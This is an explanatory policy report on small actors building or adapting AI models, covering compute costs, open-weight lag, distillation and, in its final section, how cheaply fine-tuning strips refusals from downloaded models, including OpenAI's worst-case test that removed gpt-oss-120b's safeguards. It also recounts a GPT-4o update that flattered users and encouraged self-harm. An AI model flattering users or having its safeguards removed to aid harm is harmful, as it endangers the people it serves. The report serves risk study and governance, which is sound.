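# Governing capable AI model development outside large institutions

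## What counts as building a model outside a large institution?

An AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that applies them. Each number sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's predictions. A model with 8 billion parameters fits in a file of about 16 gigabytes, smaller than many video games. Anyone who has that file can run, copy or change the model.

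Developers make such a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, they run a very large body of text, images or audio through the network so that it picks up general knowledge. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data or tasks, such as medical notes or examples of how to refuse a dangerous request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and describes pre-training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning takes far less computing, although it can take a lot of human labour.

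Distillation is a cheap way to fine-tune a model, and it matters most to people without much money. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already exists, but it can spread a capability quickly. It works even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the student needs only the outputs.

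The developer of a finished model also decides how much of it to release. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Some also let customers fine-tune the model through that interface, but the company still holds the altered model and can inspect or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can later delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep them.

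Open weight is a weaker term than open source, which under the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models with available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. So for most current downloads, an outsider can alter the model but could not repeat its training.

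Someone outside a large institution can use an open-weight model exactly as downloaded, modify it by further training, or train a new one from scratch. Only training from scratch is "building a model" in the strict sense. But slightly modifying a strong model may well produce something more capable, and more dangerous, than training a weak one from scratch.

### Three routes

A "small actor" is an individual or group without a large laboratory's money, staff or data centres, which roughly means anyone who spends up to a few million dollars on a model. The easiest way for a small actor to build a model is to adapt a downloaded one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced which were derived from which, and found that one IBM language model had 146 derivatives. Some adaptation involves no training. Quantisation, for example, stores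 each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on a smaller machine. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups which mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Other people trade adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's style or subject and leave the original untouched.

A small actor can instead rent chips and pre-train a new model on them. The usual reference chip is the H100, which Nvidia has sold since 2022. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly billing, a one-hour minimum, no contract and set-up in about 90 seconds. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out across every type of chip in early 2026. People also rent the same chips to fine-tune and run models, so a provider can infer very little from a one-day rental about what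 the customer is doing.

Pooling machines over the ordinary internet is the newest route and technically the hardest. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge volumes of data. Data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while home connections carry hundreds of megabits. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that an exchange that has to finish before the next training step can begin would take tens of minutes over a home connection, whereas a step in a data centre takes under a second. They redesigned the training process around this limit and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which participants could join and leave freely.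 However, each participant supplied eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are data-centre chips.

### How much computing each activity takes

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, puts all of these efforts on one scale. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more, as *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) explains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula to both pre-training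 and ordinary fine-tuning, and counts a token again each time the developer repeats the data.

By the rule, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens needs 6 × (8×10⁹) × 10⁹, or 4.8×10¹⁹ FLOP. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and the software keeps it working at 40% of that, the job takes 120,000 seconds, or roughly 33 hours on one chip.

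EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts mid-October 2026 prices at $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The hobbyist's bill is therefore about $90 to $120. But SemiAnalysis found that one-year contract prices rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found list prices from about $2 to $12 an hour. Even at $12 an hour, the job costs around $400. Failed attempts and the labour of preparing the data are extra, and will often cost more than renting the chip.

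A billion tokens is also a lot of data for fine-tuning. If each of the 1,000 examples in a small distillation set were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take 20 minutes and cost about a dollar.

Adapter training and reinforcement learning need different compute counts, though neither changes the order of magnitude. Many people freeze the original weights and train only an adapter. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) points out that the frozen weights are still used in every training step, so this saves less compute than the small number of trained weights suggests. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training rewards the good ones, takes more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds one forward pass to generate each attempt and another to compare it with a reference model, for a total of about ten operations per parameter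 per token.

Pre-training counts as building a model. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the same rule to a range of published models. The table compares two of them with the fine-tuning example, the two pooled runs and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that EU law presumes a model above this threshold poses systemic risk.

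| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tuning example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 8 billion | 1 billion | 4.8×10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Agora's pooled run | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10²² | about 540 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8×10²² | 1,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ | about 9,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7×10²⁴ | about 36,000 |
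| EU line | – | – | 10²⁵ | about 200,000 |

Much of what looks like model-building outside large institutions is a small amount of work added to an expensive training run that someone else carried out. For example, a hobbyist who downloads Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens adds about one part in 36,000 to the compute Alibaba used to train it.

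### Who the small actors are

Download data from Hugging Face give a rough idea of who is building models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' models made up about 70% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. The share for unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39% over the same period, while the share for universities stayed at about 9%. These figures don't mean that hobbyists will soon build better models than Google, because downloads measure popularity rather than effort and many of the individuals' models are adaptations of a company's work. Most of the models in circulation are also small, and the median download in 2025 had 406 million parameters.

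Hobbyists mostly want a model for their own use, such as one that draws in a particular style, plays a character they can talk to or works offline as an assistant. They often need only a gaming graphics card and some free evenings. Thousands began making adapters after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, and they usually share them for free.

A start-up needs a product, and its investors' money can rent a cluster, whereas a hobbyist rents a single chip. Training Sarvam-1, a 2-billion-parameter model from an Indian start-up, took 4 trillion tokens and about 4.8×10²² FLOP, according to *ÜberWeb*. Start-ups also have a registered address, customers and something to lose, so a regulator can locate and fine them. University groups want publishable results. They tend to have plenty of skill, a share in an academic cluster and little cash. They have more reason than a company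 to release their data and code along with the weights, because other researchers need these to check the work.

Criminal groups need a model that does not refuse their requests and leaves no record with a provider, but they seldom need the best one available. An open-weight model on their own machine meets these needs once someone has trained it not to refuse. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, urges the British government to clarify its investigatory powers before criminal use of such models becomes routine.

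The organisers of token-funded networks give cryptocurrency tokens (unrelated to the tokens of text above) to people who contribute computing, so a large run can go ahead without any one company paying the whole bill. The contributors may be strangers in many countries, and it is not obvious which of them a law should treat as the developer. Avraham and colleagues propose rewarding participants with collective ownership of the model instead, and in their design each participant holds only part of the weights. Their run still relied on a central service that admitted machines one by one, so a regulator would have had at least the operator of that service to contact.

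### Why early rules covered only large developers

The first rules based on training compute left out nearly all of these people by design. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 both attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that supports such thresholds as a first filter, explains that compute roughly tracks what a model can do, and that developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Because cutting-edge runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, a threshold can pick out the potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, academic institutions or individual researchers.

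Large training runs are also hard to hide. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The chips alone draw more than 11 megawatts, at about 700 watts each. A run of this size requires a purpose-built site, a power contract and a very large order of chips, so a regulator with a small staff could plausibly keep track of everyone able to attempt one.

This arrangement works as long as dangerous capabilities require a large training run and stay with whoever carried it out. As methods improve, the run required gets smaller. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a given level of performance needs a sixteenth of the compute after three years, and the article accepts that many more actors will then reach it. Open release spreads capabilities much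 faster, since a single download transfers the whole capability, and the recipient may then run nothing larger than the $100 job worked out above.

Supporters of rules for the frontier alone can reply, as the article does, that if the most advanced developers behave responsibly, everyone else gains time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This is a fair point, but its force depends on how long the delay lasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published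 by the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that open-source AI is already spreading among malicious groups outside any state's control, and that policy has yet to catch up.

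## How capable a model can a small group build, and at what cost?

### What anyone can download

The most capable model a small group can get is almost always one that somebody else trained and released. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The institute's October 2025 estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

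Epoch derives the lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. These scores are rough. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 spans about 11 points, while the average gap between open and closed models was only 8.

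In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. On one of Epoch's measures, an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored on its release nearly eight months earlier. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

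*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures for open-weight models of any size, dated 3 December 2026. It uses another Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than one averaged over the months between releases. The American open-weight leader, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

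Open-weight models overtake one another quickly. In September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, led them on Artificial Analysis' main index with 46 points (Franzen, *Better than DeepSeek*, 2026). A month later, K3.1 Pro scored about 55 (Huxiu, *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的*, 2026).

### What benchmark tuning hides

Developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on practice tasks that closely copy the test. Test questions and answers can also leak into the training data. Some tuning is unintentional, because tasks with checkable answers are the easiest both to train on and to turn into benchmarks.

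*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, tried to measure how long open models take to match closed ones on 17 benchmarks. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open one doing so. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which can degrade them slightly, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private maths benchmarks.

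Tests that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show the same pattern more sharply. K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and both matched or beat the best closed models. Amazon also tested the models on programming tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on these, Ergo 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6. On very long tasks, the closed Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo 20.5. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own tasks is weak evidence because Amazon makes Ergo, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails its competitors.

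Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Agent Arena ranks models by how they do on people's actual work, using signals such as whether users confirm that a task is done or complain about it. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models there and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has widened since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They picked different benchmarks for each era and timed how long open models took to match that era's first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months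 to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first leading agents. Both results can be true, because a closed laboratory may have moved well ahead again by the time an open model matches its earlier one. The halving rests on only three eras, which the researchers defined themselves. They still prefer the closed Fable 5 for daily work, although the open Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

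Tests of particular skills give similar lags. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most 2025 models. AISI paired each open model with an earlier closed one of similar performance. Its US counterpart, CAISI, compared models available at the same time and found the open GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. By October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the next version, 6 to 7 months behind.

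Open-weight models are probably three to six months behind the best closed models on public tests, and perhaps six to ten months behind on tasks their developers could not prepare for.

### The hardware to run the best ones

Downloading a leading model is free, but running it costs money. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network is divided into many small sub-networks, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The amount of calculation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, but the machine has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory.

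Kimi K3 is the same size. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, downloaded the model's weights and found that they take up 1.56 terabytes, about fifty times what a gaming card holds. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Runpod rents eight B300s for $71.92 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. Hyperstack got K3 working on 32 of the older H100s for $64 an hour. A start-up or a well-funded criminal group could afford this for as long as it had work for the model, but most hobbyists could not.

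A small group can pay by the token instead of running its own copy of a model. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu. Open models are often cheap to use this way. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for the closed Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But paying by the token means sending every request to someone else's server, so the group loses the privacy of running its own copy.

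### A cost ladder for training

At the 40% of full speed assumed earlier, an H100 gets through 1.44×10¹⁸ operations in an hour. So:

H100-hours ≈ FLOP ÷ (1.44×10¹⁸)

The table applies this at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

| FLOP | H100-hours | Rental cost | A project near this rung | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 69 | $190 | Sky-T1, a fine-tune (2×10²⁰) | A Berkeley laboratory and its sponsors |
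| 10²¹ | 690 | $1,900 | DeepScaleR, a fine-tune (at most 1.7×10²¹) | Berkeley researchers and their sponsors |
| 10²² | 6,900 | $19,000 | Agora's pooled run (2.6×10²²) | Participants, who supplied the machines |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $190,000 | Marin's Snowball, from scratch (1.2×10²³) | The non-profit Open Athena, using Google chips |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.9 million | INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune (at most 1.1×10²⁴) | Prime Intellect, a start-up |
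| | | | Marin 535B, from scratch (2.5×10²⁴) | Open Athena and the Huang Foundation |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $19 million | Qwen3-Max (1.5×10²⁵) | Alibaba |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $190 million | GPT-5 (6.6×10²⁵) | OpenAI |

The figures for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 are estimates that Epoch AI marks as speculative. The two figures calculated from chip-hours are upper limits, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text and rarely keeps the chips at 40% utilization.

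DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. From those parameter and token counts, the formula predicts 2.3 million GPU-hours, about 14% below the reported figure.

The ladder's prices cover only the final run, not salaries or the experiments that lead up to it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project, before training its largest model, ran just over 1,000 small experiments solely to decide how much of each kind of text to use. A customer also can't count on renting thousands of linked chips for months at the same hourly rate per chip as a single chip.

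Five million dollars now pays for about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of what Epoch estimates was used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2025. That much compute is still well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What small groups have made at each price

The cheapest projects on the ladder date from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model answers hard questions better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, and university groups wanted to reproduce the effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $19 today, less than the bottom rung. In Epoch's data, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 47% to about 60%.

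Sky-T1, from the University of California, Berkeley, was trained on 17,000 examples in 19 hours on eight H100s, at a reported cost of $450. DeepScaleR, also from Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to a model of only 1.5 billion parameters for about $4,500. Its score on an American maths contest rose from 29% to 43%, just above o1-preview's 40%. This was an achievement on one kind of problem, but DeepScaleR was not a substitute for o1-preview in general work.

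Since then, companies have started selling fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data or writes the training instructions, and the provider supplies the chips and deals with crashes. In late 2025 Together AI charged about 50 cents per million tokens to fine-tune a model of up to 16 billion parameters, so a billion tokens would cost about $500. That is several times the price of renting the chip directly, but the customer needs much less skill.

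Hosted services matter most for very large models. Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens takes only about 6×10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,200 of H100 time. But ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total, which requires more than 150 B300s. Training an adapter instead avoids most of that memory use. Thinking Machines Lab's adapter-training service, Tinker, already offered a trillion-parameter Kimi model in December 2025. The provider sees the customer's data and can refuse the job.

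INTELLECT-3 is the most ambitious fine-tune on the ladder. Prime Intellect, a venture-funded company in San Francisco that also rents out computing, released it in November 2025. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, and spent two months on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with 512 H200 chips. That took about 740,000 chip-hours, including experiments, which would cost about $2 million at the H100 price. Prime Intellect reported 90.8% on the 2024 edition of the same maths contest, against 84.6% for Z.ai's finished version, and 74.4% against 73.3% on the science questions. So a start-up with a few million dollars could improve on a large developer's work, though much more in maths than in science.

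### Marin and the meaning of "small"

Marin is the largest project here that started from scratch. David Hall and Percy Liang created it at Stanford in 2024, and its engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to universities. In August 2026 they began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2.3×10¹⁰) × (1.8×10¹³), or about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. The team expected to finish pre-training on 1 December, but *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that they finished on 5 November.

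Marin has ten full-time staff, up from one a year earlier, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Hall described the training run as going "almost boringly well". Ten people can now manage a training run that would have been among the largest in the world a few years ago.

The group training Marin's 535-billion-parameter model could not have paid for the computing itself. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the foundation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated it. Google had donated chips for earlier Marin models. At H100 prices, the ladder puts the run at $4.7 million, but the true value was probably higher. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reported that Marin was using 11 of Nvidia's GB200 systems, each with 72 chips. Running those 792 chips for eleven weeks takes nearly 1.5 million chip-hours,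 which would cost $4 million at the H100 price and $13 million at Runpod's price for B300s. A GB200 chip falls between the two in age and speed.

A criminal group or an anonymous hobbyist could not have built a model the way Marin did, because donors of this kind want to know whom they are helping and Marin publishes its code, data and training logs as it goes. Its success shows that the necessary skill has spread to small teams, but not that they can get the chips unnoticed.

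After pre-training, the 535-billion-parameter model also needs post-training to become a useful assistant. This stage uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a model to follow instructions and work through problems. Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter Marin model from October 2026, is the best guide to how that may go. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) placed it nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. Feuer explains that the free software for reinforcement learning is immature and that very little good training data for it is public. Other start-ups buy private data and hire large engineering teams.

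### What fine-tuning adds and what it draws out

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already exposed s1's base model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand worked examples only activated it. So few examples can't contain much science or mathematics, which makes the s1 result hard to explain as ordinary learning.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The trained versions did much better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts, often a few hundred, the base models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to choose reliably among solutions they could already find.

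*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one of Alibaba's maths models still gained 21 percentage points on a standard maths test when it was trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other developers' models, so most of the gain came from something already in Alibaba's model. This is a reason to distrust any cheap method that its inventors have tested on only one base model.

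But fine-tuning can add abilities if there is enough of it. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia researchers ran reinforcement learning on a small model for much longer than usual, and it began to solve some problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the same on a large scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of subject areas. The score on Artificial Analysis' main index rose from about 44 to 55 without any new pre-training. That improvement took a big company's chips and a huge collection of practice tasks, which Feuer found were not publicly available.

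For a small actor, fine-tuning costs less the closer the base model already is to having the desired ability. Teaching a style, a format or a narrow skill costs tens or hundreds of dollars. Removing a model's refusals costs about the same, because it takes away a behavior rather than adding knowledge. Making a weak model good at unfamiliar, difficult work costs more, and no small group has done it across the full range of such work.

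### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Distillation lowers the cost because copying a good way to solve a problem takes far less computing than finding one. In DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on the maths contest after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was instead simply fine-tuned on answers from the much larger R1. The small model could imitate reasoning that it had not discovered by itself.

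Distilled models can also be very small. Epoch's data include an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled in May 2025. It scored 61% on the graduate-level science questions, one point more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored seven months earlier, when Sonnet was among the best models in the world. That comparison covers only one benchmark, and it is the kind that distillation suits best. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that early imitators of ChatGPT picked up its confident style but not its factual knowledge. Reasoning seems to transfer better, though a distilled model still learns mainly what its training examples cover.

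Better algorithms also lower the cost of training from scratch. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls to a tenth in a little over two years. The full range implies about a year and a half to nearly four years.

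Small actors may gain less than that average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. It also found that progress for small models was far slower than earlier estimates implied.

Recent cases show that large gains in training efficiency are still possible. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe needs 6.7 times less compute than the project's earlier design, although the actual speed-up was 3.6 times on the older Google chips the project used. Epoch gives almost the same capability score to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and DeepSeek's updated R1, from May, but estimates that R1 took about an eighth as much compute to train as Claude.

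In the most dramatic example, from biology, Open Athena says that MarinDNA, a 1-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences, is competitive with the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 and needed about 1,980 times less training compute. Evo 2 took roughly 2×10²⁴ FLOP, so MarinDNA would have taken about 10²¹, or some $2,000 of H100 time. If the claim holds up, the cost of training a specialised scientific model can fall within two years from the most a small actor can afford to the price of a laptop.

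Recent savings have come from better methods and from copying rather than from cheaper hardware, since rental prices for H100s rose through the winter of 2025–26.

### The dispute over distillation

The United States and China are in a diplomatic dispute over distillation. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. In the same report, an American official called it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one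 factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation cannot fully explain the capabilities of a model such as K3.1 Pro, which its developer improved through large-scale reinforcement learning and which matches or beats the leading closed models on some public tests. But distillation would help explain why the lag is so short and why Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar work.

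None of the accused companies is a small actor, but the dispute matters to small actors because they start from these companies' models. If American laboratories blocked distillation, the next generation of free base models might be weaker or arrive later. Models that people have already downloaded would be unaffected, and anyone could still distill from them.

### What was built and what was inherited

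Fine-tuning s1 cost less than $50, and in February 2025 newspapers presented that as the cost of building a rival to o1. Alibaba had already trained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost nearly $7 million at today's prices. The s1 team's fine-tuning used about 1/350,000 as much compute, and a Google model had generated the reasoning in its training examples.

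Sky-T1 used the same base model and added about one part in 16,000 to its training compute. The split was more even for INTELLECT-3. By the formula, Z.ai spent about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP on the base model, and Prime Intellect added at most 1.1×10²⁴. Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning was substantial work, and the company published the software it wrote for that training. But it could not have afforded both the base model and the later training on a small actor's budget.

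Marin did not build on existing weights, but it still depended on large developers. It used donated chips and text from 152 open datasets, and Held notes that most of the volume came from a handful of laboratories. Its staff contributed the design, the data selection and a training run that ended weeks ahead of schedule. They lacked the private practice data and years of post-training experience that went into the Kimi and Qwen models, which anyone can download for free. This is a large part of why Snowball came out nine to fifteen months behind its open-weight peers.

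## Do a downloaded model's safeguards survive further training?

When a company hosts its own model, most of the safeguards are outside the model. Separate programs screen requests and answers, staff look for patterns of misuse, and the company can check who its customers are and ban them. It can also withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies.

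None of these outer safeguards survives a download. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user runs both programs and can switch the filter off. The only remaining protection is what the developer trained into the weights, which in most models is a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

### Why refusals come off easily

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has already learned virology, chemistry and programming from its pre-training data. They do this by fine-tuning it on examples of declining such requests, which changes when the model uses its knowledge but does not remove it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) review a long line of research on this point and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

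Because the knowledge is still in the model, removing refusals costs only tens or hundreds of dollars, and many people needn't pay even that because others have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled, according to Casper and colleagues. A company can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

So the released model's refusal rate is very weak evidence of what a determined person could do with it. OpenAI accepted this before releasing gpt-oss.

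### OpenAI's worst-case study

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of the company's open-weight model for more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted OpenAI's Aidan Clark on the reason: "This one can't be deprecated".

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the testing, which examined how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if a skilled attacker trained it further for harm. The imagined attacker was comparable to the richest small actors, with good engineers, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not afford to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's staff played the attacker, using the company's own training methods.

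They compared the results with the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They also asked whether the altered model would be more capable than the open-weight models anyone could already download.

The staff first removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general benchmarks. The staff then trained it further, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology.

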